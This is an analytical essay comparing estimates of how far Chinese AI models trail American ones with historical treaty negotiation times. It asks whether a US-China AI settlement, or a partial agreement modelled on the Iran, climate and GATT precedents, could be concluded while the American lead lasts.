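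The eight-month estimate reported that May came from CAISI's tests of V4 Pro, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in April. CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro appeared to match American models only two months old. In its technical paper, however, DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two of them were not public. It put GPT-5.5, the best American model it tested, 460 points ahead of V4 Pro on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

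In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it level overall with an American model released six months earlier, and level in hacking ability with one released in February. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a similar gap in hacking ability, of four months on short tasks and just under seven on long simulated attacks, compared with six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. But it warns that open models may not match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

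### The argument over Kimi K3

Before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US led China in AI by six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. The headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, suggested three to five months, down from six to nine.

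The shortest estimates rely on rankings in which K3 came just behind the newest American models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated the gap at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the popular Artificial Analysis index, but that index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary score calculated with Epoch AI's method.

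K3's results were very uneven. Users ranked it first among models at writing code for web pages, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, it scored about 39 per cent, while some American models scored close to 90. K3 also trailed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, completing an average of 17 steps against 28.5 for the best American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to write an exploit, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

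K3 had caught up in some commercial coding work but was clearly behind in hacking, which matters more to a government deciding what to pay for early access to a model like Mythos Preview. scaling01 extended the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai and estimated that one of them would match Mythos Preview 6.6 to 12.5 months after its April 2026 announcement. This is close to the six to twelve months Anthropic's founder expected, but both are forecasts.

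Reports from the autumn differ on whether China is catching up with the US in AI. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap in October at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and that export controls and a crackdown on the copying of American models were putting pressure on Chinese developers.

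| Source | What it compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models in hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 by Epoch AI's method, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
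| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

### Public tests and percentages

*How far behind are open models?* measures how long after the first closed model an open one reached each score on 17 benchmarks. The gap was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks, which anyone can download, and eight to ten months on private ones, probably because some developers train their models on the public test questions or on very similar tasks. Counting only Chinese open models made almost no difference to the results since mid-2024.

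The estimate from private tests may be somewhat too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can make them perform slightly worse, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath. Still, CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to it, though that also rests partly on private tests. I put more weight on the private tests because a government buying AI capability cares about problems the models weren't trained on.

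*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap in Bloomberg Intelligence's scores fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June. A percentage gap is harder to interpret than a lead in months because it depends heavily on how hard the test is. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on a science quiz that both nearly mastered and 34 points behind on a private programming test.

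Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the American lead at 2.7 per cent in users' ratings. Such ratings usually work like chess ratings, in which only the difference in points matters, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing which answers users prefer. If the leader has 1,500 points, a 2.7 per cent lead is about 40 points, which means users prefer its answer in about 56 per cent of comparisons.

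### Distillation, unreleased models and chips

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Defense One (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. Nobody outside the companies knows how much this helped. If it helped a lot, the leader has some control over how quickly rivals catch up, because they cannot distil a model they cannot query.

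Public tests also leave out models that developers keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In scaling01's view, K3 seemed to catch up mostly because American companies were holding back their best models. If that is right, the true lead was longer than public tests showed. But a hidden model is awkward to use in negotiations, as the F-117 was, because the other side has to be persuaded that it exists.

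A score also describes a single copy of a model, and a country with more chips can run more copies and run them faster. The United States could therefore do more with AI than China even if their models were equally good. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 per cent. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says export controls have left China with a large and growing deficit.

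### Nearly four years in front

American models have led Epoch AI's index since January 2023, when its data begin. They were still ahead on scaling01's version of the index in July 2026, and the autumn reports also showed China behind, so the American lead has lasted nearly four years.

American developers have stayed ahead by advancing more often than Chinese developers catch up. They set at least six records in Epoch AI's scores between 18 November 2025 and 23 April 2026, with never more than eight weeks between one record and the next.

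Only a few American companies hold this lead. In July 2026, scaling01 found that OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index, but Google was already behind them. Projections of when the lead might end also depend on the scale used. If the trends continue, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's scale.

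### If AI does the research

AI that could do AI research might lengthen the American lead, because the country with the best AI would then improve it fastest. The opposing view is that China would copy that AI as quickly as it has copied earlier American AI.

An invented example illustrates the dispute. Suppose that in month 0 the United States reaches a level of AI that triples its rate of progress, and that China is seven months behind. By month 7, the United States has made as much progress as would have taken 21 months at the old rate. When China reaches the same point depends on how much its own research speeds up.

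| What happens in China | Reaches the American level of month 7 in | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Research also triples in speed from month 7 | Month 14 | 7 months |
| Research speeds up by only half from month 7, for lack of chips | Month 21 | 14 months |
| China steals the American model in month 1 and triples its speed | Month 8 | 1 month |

If both countries speed up equally, catch-up time does not change, because China still reaches each level of capability seven months after the United States. But the gap in capability at any moment is three times as large, so a lead of the same length might give the United States a larger advantage. Catch-up time would grow only if China gained less from automated research than the United States did.

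The difference in computing power is the best reason to expect automated AI research to widen the American lead, since automated researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. Some evidence points the other way. The Chinese model K3 matched the best American model at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster, so Chinese researchers would have good AI assistants too. Chinese companies have also improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, even though the Americans had better AI to help them. That may only be because following is easier than leading, or because the index rewards skills that are easy to train for.

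It is not yet clear how much AI is speeding up research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one company.

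Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt. Decrypt also reported that the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building newer AI a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

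These accounts can all be true, because the AI Futures Project's estimate concerns a single company and Kavukcuoglu spoke about recent gains. DeepMind's steady measurements are better evidence than a remark in an interview, but they cover only one developer up to October. The published gaps are also inconclusive. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models, including Chinese ones, had been falling further behind since January 2025, whereas UK AISI found a narrower gap in hacking in mid-2026 than through most of 2025. Neither figure would reflect an acceleration that began inside a company late in 2026 and produced models it has not released.

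## Could a full AI settlement be concluded in time

Chinese developers have taken about seven months on average to match American models, and few treaties limiting a technology took so little time to negotiate. In an early forecast from 2023, Oliver Guest of the research group Rethink Priorities gave four years as his best guess for how long the United States and China would need to agree on limits to AI training.

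The agreement he had in mind would ban training runs that looked likely to produce powerful AI its makers could not control. The parties would log what their chips were doing, admit inspectors to data centres and stop exporting AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

### Guest's four years

Guest started from five reference classes, groups of past agreements whose averages he used as a first forecast.

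| Reference class | What Guest counted | Weight | Mean, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow | Formal talks to signature | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key kinds of nuclear weapon (SALT I, INF, Non-Proliferation Treaty) | Formal talks to signature | 20% | 3.9 |
| Richer countries' safeguards agreements with the IAEA | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the safeguards agreement's entry into force | 20% | 9.4 |
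| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is

0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2 = 4.54,

or about four and a half years. (Guest's table at first gave the longest time in each class by mistake, so older copies show higher figures.)

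The average mixes three ways of counting. The last two classes use data that Simonelli compiled and start from a written proposal, which can come well before formal talks. The safeguards class does not measure negotiation in the usual sense, and leaving it out changes the average a lot, to 3.3 years across the other four classes. One reason to keep it is that no other class shows how long inspectors waited for access. But some countries in the class were slow because nobody was in a hurry, and Euratom's inspectors were already at work in much of western Europe.

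Guest then adjusted the average for AI. His largest adjustment was for fear, since he expected leaders who believed in a catastrophic risk to move faster than past leaders had. He also thought language models might help negotiators find compromises, and that researchers could do some of the preparatory work in advance. But AI would be somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons, and international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War. His final estimate was four years, with a 90 per cent interval from two to eight years.

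Guest starts timing before formal talks begin, at what he calls a risk awareness moment, when concern about extreme risks is high enough to make extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. He thought fear would bring about formal talks within months of that moment.

The four years apply only to talks that would succeed. Guest defined serious negotiations as ones so well motivated that they would eventually produce an agreement unless a catastrophe came first. He gave them a 40 per cent chance of happening, even if officials and the public in the United States and China had become alarmed and campaigners were pushing hard for a deal. He reached that figure by multiplying a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what to ask for by a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would follow. He found no data on how often proposed agreements get made,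 so both of these numbers are judgements.

### A shorter estimate from Bristol

A follow-up report from the Bristol AI Safety Centre, also from 2023, examined whether Guest's agreement could come soon enough to be useful. It first guessed that frightened governments might settle within one to two years, perhaps by agreeing on principles and leaving the details for later. It then adopted Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had done more research. The report estimated that getting oversight to work would take another six to twelve months, or as little as one to three if chip companies cooperated beforehand.

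The Bristol report concluded that there was at least a 40 per cent chance of enough time to conclude a full settlement. That figure was based largely on forecasts of when AI would transform the economy, which had a middle estimate of 2045. Many forecasters now expect powerful AI much sooner, so the 40 per cent is out of date. The intuitive estimate of one to two years does not depend on those forecasts, and it is still a useful alternative to Guest's figure.

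### The chance of signing before China catches up

Guest imagined his forecast as roughly lognormal, a curve on which taking twice as long as the median is as likely as taking half as long. The chance of a signature within *t* years is then

P(*t*) = Φ(ln(*t*/4) / σ), where σ = ln 2 / 1.645 ≈ 0.42.

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With this σ, 90 per cent of outcomes fall between two and eight years. The following calculation compares Guest's curve with several lengths of American lead, a comparison he did not make himself.

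| Time available | What lasts about that long | Chance of signature |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Average Chinese catch-up time, 2023 to 2025 | About 1 in 400,000 |
| 14 months | The longest gap in that period | 0.2% |
| 2 years | The widest lead Anthropic hopes for by 2028 | 5% |
| 4 years | American time in front so far | 50% |

The last two chances come directly from Guest's interval and median. The first two depend on the exact shape of the curve far below two years, about which he gave no opinion, so a figure like 1 in 400,000 is not credible.

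Of the 19 signed agreements from the Washington naval treaty to the Council of Europe's AI convention, three took about seven months or less from first formal talks to signature, and six took 14 months or less. If Guest's curve described treaties in general, even one agreement within seven months would be extremely unlikely.

Most of the fast cases had a head start. New START reused an older treaty, and the Montreal Protocol's negotiators already had a draft. The Washington conference is the most encouraging exception, but Hughes arrived with a complete plan, and the ships it covered were easy to count. A forecast still has to allow for the chance that an AI agreement will be one of the easy ones. Guest's clock also makes a head start possible, because it starts when fear sets in, and much of the work may be done by then. Governments signed the partial test ban about nine months after the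 Cuban missile crisis, but they had already been negotiating in Geneva for years. Guest's curve puts the chance of a signature that soon at about 1 in 28,000.

One way to correct the curve is to keep Guest's median of four years but use the spread of the 19 agreements, which is nearly three times as wide (σ ≈ 1.18).

| Time since the start | Agreements signed by then, out of 19 | Guest's curve | Guest's median with the wider spread |
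|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 (16%) | Almost none | 5% |
| 14 months | 6 (32%) | 0.2% | 15% |
| 2 years | 7 (37%) | 5% | 28% |
| 4 years | 13 (68%) | 50% | 50% |

The wider curve is probably too wide. It is based on treating the Outer Space Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as equally good guides to AI, and it implies a 5 per cent chance that successful talks would last more than 28 years. The true odds likely lie between the two curves. Talks that eventually succeed probably have at most a few per cent chance of doing so within seven months, and perhaps a 5 to 10 per cent chance within 14.

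All these figures leave out talks that fail or never become serious. Multiplying by Guest's 40 per cent reduces the wider curve's chances to 2 per cent within seven months, 6 per cent within 14 months, 11 per cent within two years and 20 per cent within four. Even these chances assume that both countries are already alarmed. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty appeared in a journal in July 2026, say the political will for it does not yet exist.

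### If staying in front is enough

If the United States bargains with its general lead, the relevant time is how much longer it will stay ahead, which nobody can measure in advance. Someone who knows only how long a lead has lasted so far can make a crude estimate by treating the present as a random moment in the lead's total duration. The chance that a lead of age *a* lasts another *t* years is then *a*/(*a* + *t*), so a four-year-old lead has an even chance of lasting at least four more years.

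Guest's median is also four years, so on this rule the talks and the lead are about equally likely to end first, whichever spread one uses. After allowing for talks that fail, the chance of a settlement in time is about 20 per cent. That is far higher than the chance within seven months, but it depends on a rule that ignores everything known about AI. In one projection by the analyst scaling01, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027. If that happens, talks that would otherwise succeed have about a 12 per cent chance of finishing in time on the wider curve and almost none on Guest's. In scaling01's other projection, China never overtakes.

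This more hopeful reading also requires the United States to keep advancing while it negotiates. If it stops, it may still have some time, because Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that a leader that halts stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes:

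speed of the follower = own research + δ × gap,

where δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning. In Gan's example a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning, and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

The mechanism is sensible, but the doubling is an assumption. Gan took both the six-month gap and the 12 months needed to close it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and fitted the model to them. If the same doubling applied to a seven-month gap, a leader that stopped would have 14 months. The extra time also depends on the American advantage in chips, because a follower with as many chips as the leader would need only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap.

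### Reasons to expect a faster agreement

The best argument that AI talks could move faster than the historical averages is that fear can speed up cooperation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a large enough threat can lead even rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. But Hiroshima frightened governments too, and four years later there was still no agreement on atomic energy. The partial test ban that followed the missile crisis required much less of both sides, since they could go on testing underground. Fear may get governments to start negotiating sooner without settling who has to give up what first. Guest also saw that frightened leaders might delay to keep their options open while they learned which safety measures worked.

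Fear of AI is also less widely shared than fear of nuclear weapons was. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which note that AI has produced nothing like the common reaction to Hiroshima. A serious accident could quickly make fear of AI more widespread.

A second reason is that two countries matter most. Gan expects this to help, and Moser and Rose found that trade talks last longer when more countries take part. But a full settlement would need other countries too, because it would have to track new chips from the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that few companies make the essential parts. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the chips themselves. This concentration makes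 tracking practical, but it also means that the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, where two of the three main makers of high-speed memory are based, would have to cooperate. Guest expected Washington to consult its allies first and then negotiate with China on behalf of the group, which would keep the main talks to two sides but add an earlier round among the allies.

Negotiators could start from existing drafts. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight detailed proposals for enforcing or verifying AI agreements, including one by Scher and colleagues, who think their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. Another proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would require audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and would let a network of government AI institutes halt development if the risks were unacceptable.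 These drafts could save months of technical work, but they are less valuable than the rolling text of the chemical weapons talks, because government delegations had argued over that text line by line. The Baruch Plan was also detailed, but that did not help once the Soviet Union rejected the order of steps.

AI itself might speed up negotiations. Language models could draft clauses, translate and test a text for loopholes in hours, and they have improved greatly since Guest allowed for their help in 2023. But drafting has rarely been the main delay. Negotiators wrote the partial test ban in only ten days, after years of deadlock.

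AI could help more with compliance. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that carry out instructions except where doing so would break a named treaty. If each side could confirm that the other's agents worked this way, it might be able to monitor them less intrusively. But the article leaves technical and legal problems unsolved, and a government would still have to verify that its rival was not also running agents without this restriction. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider an AI inspector that both sides trust to examine secret models and report only whether they comply. They say it would need favourable developments in the technology. At present it is hard to see why either government would trust an inspector that the other could have tampered with.

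### Reasons to expect a slower one

AI has no agreed unit that negotiators can count, as naval negotiators could count battleships and SALT negotiators could count silos. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification uses physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, while no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

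The usual substitute is computing power, measured as either the total operations in a training run or the speed of a group of chips. Inspectors can count chips, but each year the count is a less reliable guide to what an AI system can do. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on a cap and how to lower it, and each government would know that the choice favoured one side's strengths.

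Much of the equipment for checking compliance also does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features in the chips, two use devices attached from outside, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They think a determined cheater could probably get round the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect most of the methods they examined to need years of research before they can be used. But they think engineers could design and test one of the more promising, a tamper-proof processor that monitors an AI chip, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

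The two governments would not necessarily have to wait for new verification technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras at once if the host let them in, and Scher and Thiergart stress that such access can often replace missing technology. But the methods that are ready now are also the most intrusive. Chemical weapons negotiators spent years settling what inspectors could see at sensitive sites, even after both superpowers had accepted inspections in principle. A data centre may hold both a company's most valuable secrets and a government's military work. Guest made only a small adjustment for verification, and the adjustment should probably be larger.

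The technology to be limited would also keep changing during the talks. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as developers learn to produce dangerous AI with fewer chips, tracking new chips and watching known data centres would still work, though at a higher cost, but finding hidden chips would become intractable. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips. Smaller ones are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips therefore have no known owner. A treaty's clause on hidden chips could become inadequate before both countries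 ratified it.

Pauses have a similar problem in Gan's model. If both countries stop developing stronger AI but go on installing chips, a government that secretly restarts can move faster than it could have when the pause began, so the other has less time to notice and respond. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than six after two years of pause. Just before month 19, the monitoring needed to deter cheating starts to cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this until almost month 32, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates, but if they are anywhere near right, a pause meant to hold while negotiators finished a full settlement would break down less than halfway through Guest's four years.

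### Observed treaties and a conjectured window

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) objects to the whole comparison because treaty durations are observations, whereas the time available for governing AI is a conjecture about a period that has not ended. Dasdan also expects that time to be short, and rates AI as harder to control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on most of eight dimensions, including military value and the difficulty of separating civilian from military uses. Dasdan says these ratings are personal judgements.

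The objection is fair, but it applies less to catch-up time than to other deadlines. The seven-month average is also an observation, though the assumption that the next gap will resemble past ones is conjecture. Guest's forecast is equally conjectural, because it applies the durations of old treaties to a kind of treaty that nobody has negotiated.

It is much harder to determine when AI will become too dangerous to leave unregulated. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project offered as a recommendation, not a prediction, supposes that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted decisively. In the scenario, the two governments reach their agreement in 2029. Talks that opened today and took Guest's four years would end in December 2030. AI Futures Project has also moved its forecasts earlier since the scenario came out.

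Both sides of the comparison are uncertain, so the table below shows how much the answer changes under different assumptions. It again covers only talks that would eventually succeed. The lower figure in each cell uses Guest's spread, and the higher one uses the spread of the 19 agreements.

| Median time to sign | Signed within 7 months | Signed within 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years (Guest) | Almost none to 5% | 0.2% to 15% |
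| 2 years | 0.2% to 15% | 10% to 32% |
| 18 months (middle of the Bristol author's first guess) | 1% to 21% | 28% to 42% |

Even the most favourable combination gives a less than even chance of signing in time, and getting inspections to work would take longer still. On either spread, the chance depends only on the ratio between the time available and the median time to sign, so halving the length of the talks helps as much as doubling the lead. Even before they are ready to negotiate, governments can help shorten the talks by testing inspection methods and agreeing on what to count.

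## Partial agreements that can be concluded sooner

If a full AI settlement would probably take longer than the American lead lasts, the United States could try to conclude part of one sooner. Governments commonly do this in four ways: an interim agreement that holds while they negotiate the rest, a framework convention with limits added later, provisional application of a treaty before it enters into force, and a political commitment, which is not legally binding and so needs no ratification.

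| Device | Example | First talks to agreed text | Text to taking effect | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim agreement | Iran, November 2013 | 40 days | 57 days | Full deal 19 months after the text |
| Framework convention | Climate, May 1992 | 15 months | 22 months | Binding cuts in force after 12 years 9 months |
| Provisional application | Trade, October 1947 | 6 months | 2 months | Permanent organisation after 47 years |
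| Political commitment | Iran, July 2015 | 16 months | 6 months | United States left after 2 years 9 months |

### Iran: a freeze and then a promise

In 2013 American officials estimated that Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months, and this period was getting shorter as Iran installed more centrifuges. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China wanted strict limits on the programme, and Iran wanted an end to sanctions. They could not settle all of this quickly, so on 24 November they agreed on a six-month freeze.

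Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent, diluted or converted its stock of 20 per cent uranium, and let inspectors into its two enrichment plants every day. In return it got sanctions relief that American officials valued at about $7 billion, much of it Iran's frozen oil money, released in instalments. The main sanctions on oil and banking stayed in place.

Without the freeze, Iran could have kept adding centrifuges throughout the talks, and the other side would have had less to protect each month. The 40 days of formal talks don't include the secret meetings between American and Iranian officials, which began in Oman in 2012.

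Iran kept to the main limits of the interim deal while negotiations continued, although they ran almost a year past their first deadline of July 2014. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had called the deal a "historic mistake", and critics argued that sanctions relief would remove Iran's reason to conclude a final agreement. But Iran still wanted the larger sanctions lifted, and because it was paid in instalments, it would have lost the next payment by leaving the talks.

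The full deal of July 2015 aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Because it was a political commitment rather than a treaty, it did not need 67 votes in the Senate. That September, 42 senators blocked a resolution to reject it. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes controls like the deal's to make an AI pause enforceable.

Iran's concessions were harder to reverse than the American ones. Before most sanctions were lifted, Iran had shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad and removed about two thirds of its centrifuges. President Trump could restore American sanctions by signing an order, and did so in 2018. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits the next year. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, as Scher and colleagues recount.

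An AI deal could be lopsided in the same way. Chips that a country has dismantled or sent abroad take a long time to replace, but a government can cancel an export licence within hours. China would have good reason to ask for a commitment that is harder to reverse than a president's promise.

### Climate: a convention in 1992 and limits in 2005

*The Post-Agreement Negotiation Process* (Spector and Korula, 1992) says that partial agreements are common on environmental problems because governments are unsure about both the science and what would be fair. Both kinds of uncertainty also apply to AI.

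Talks on a climate convention opened in February 1991, and governments adopted the text in May 1992. More than 150 countries signed it at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro the following month. The convention called for richer countries to adopt policies aimed at returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but did not require them to meet that target. The United States published a plan in October 1993 to save 66 million tonnes of carbon a year by 2000. Drennen (1994), in a review of *Environmental Diplomacy*, pointed out that within a year official forecasts for 1995 were about 65 million tonnes above the plan's projection.

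The Kyoto Protocol added binding emissions targets in December 1997, after what *Contrasting Approaches* (Benedick, 1999) calls two years of hard negotiations. It covered only industrialised countries and entered into force in 2005. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was going to miss its target.

At Copenhagen in 2009, governments turned to voluntary pledges instead. C2ES's *Durban Platform Issues and Options* (2012) describes two decades of wavering between binding targets and actions that each country defines for itself. The Paris Agreement of December 2015, which took four years from its mandate, combined the two by requiring countries to submit plans but letting them choose their own targets. Even the duty to submit is weak in practice. Finke reports that by September 2025, only 57 of 194 parties had submitted the plans due that February.

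The convention's secretariat, reporting rules and yearly conference survived the Kyoto Protocol's troubles, and governments used them to negotiate the Paris Agreement. This saved some time but did not get governments to agree on how much each should cut emissions, and the United States has since left the agreement twice.

### Susskind and Ozawa's critique

In 1992 Lawrence Susskind and Connie Ozawa, two specialists in environmental negotiation, criticized the method of signing a convention first and protocols later. Susskind argues at length in his 1994 book *Environmental Diplomacy* that the method is slow, so damage continues while diplomats negotiate, and that it pulls the text towards whatever the most reluctant country will accept. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, requires "environmentally sound" disposal but leaves each country to decide what that means.

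Susskind also argued that vague early terms can do harm later. Governments can write convenient principles into a convention because nobody yet has to face the consequences, and those principles then restrict what a protocol can do. He accepted that conventions keep research going, give campaigners something to point to, and allow time for opposition at home to weaken.

Parson (1997), in *International Environmental Negotiations*, found the point about early principles persuasive but thought Susskind blamed too much on the method. Parson argued that talks are slow and weak partly because countries' interests differ, and that powerful states dominate under any procedure.

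The ozone and climate treaties support Parson's view. Governments used the same method for both, but binding limits came two and a half years after the Vienna Convention on ozone and more than five years after the climate convention. The climate limits then did not take effect for another seven years. Drennen noted that many people had also criticised the Vienna Convention as weak. The method probably matters less than the cost of the limits. A few companies made CFCs and could sell replacements, whereas cutting carbon emissions affects almost every industry. Frontier AI also has few producers, but so far they have no safer substitute to sell.

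Susskind instead proposed a fixed timetable, with six months to define a problem and at most two years to negotiate commitments. Governments would also agree in advance on what to do if some measurable event, or trigger, occurred. Parson saw three difficulties with triggers. Governments would have to agree on both the trigger and the response, the response would have to still be right when the trigger occurred, and governments would have to agree that it had occurred. Scientists had needed ten years to establish that ozone was declining worldwide, and any government that wanted to avoid acting could have found an expert to deny it.

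### Trade: provisional for 47 years

In 1947, 23 countries met in Geneva to negotiate tariff cuts. The United States had by far the strongest economy, but the president's authority to cut tariffs without a new vote in Congress was due to expire in June 1948. The countries finished the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) that October. Eight of them, including the United States, Britain and France, began applying it provisionally on 1 January 1948, without waiting for ratification.

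The GATT was meant to become part of a new International Trade Organization (ITO). Governments signed the ITO's charter in March 1948, but the US Congress never approved it, and President Truman stopped seeking its approval in 1950. The GATT remained in force as a provisional arrangement, and its members held eight rounds of talks that cut average tariffs on industrial goods in rich countries to a small fraction of their former level. The World Trade Organization replaced the GATT in 1995 and took over its rules.

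Some of the temporary compromises became permanent too. Governments had agreed to apply many of the rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. The new organisation's rules kept one of these exceptions, which still stands, for an American law that reserves domestic shipping for American-built vessels.

Provisional application has been used for only 3 per cent of the treaties registered with the United Nations since 1945, according to an estimate the UN cites. One of the largest uses came in 1994, when governments rewrote the deep-sea mining rules of the Law of the Sea Convention. States that had supported the new text had to apply it from that November unless they opted out in writing.

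A government can provisionally apply only the parts of a treaty that its existing law allows. An American president could relax controls on chip exports to China on the day a treaty is signed, but would probably need Congress to cap AI training by private companies. The United States might therefore relax its export controls before it limits its own companies, and China would have to decide whether it could accept that order.

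### What makes early terms last

The GATT lasted mainly because a country that left risked losing the lower tariffs that every other member had given it. Only a handful ever left. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, compares the Montreal Protocol, which had credible sanctions, with Kyoto, which did not. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, because a state can otherwise quit to avoid a penalty.

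China would lose access to American chips or models by leaving an agreement, but that access is worth less each year as China's own chips and models improve. Terms that depend on it will weaken as the American lead shrinks. Benefits that come from the other members, such as open markets or knowing what a rival's data centres are doing, should last longer.

Limits also last better when parties can tighten them without a new treaty. The Montreal Protocol's parties could deepen their cuts by a vote. Kyoto's second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, needed an amendment that entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. But the voting rule may get too much credit. According to Parson, Patrick Szell, a British lawyer who took part in the ozone talks, said that campaigners pushed through strong measures whenever public concern was high, and governments did not reverse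 them afterwards.

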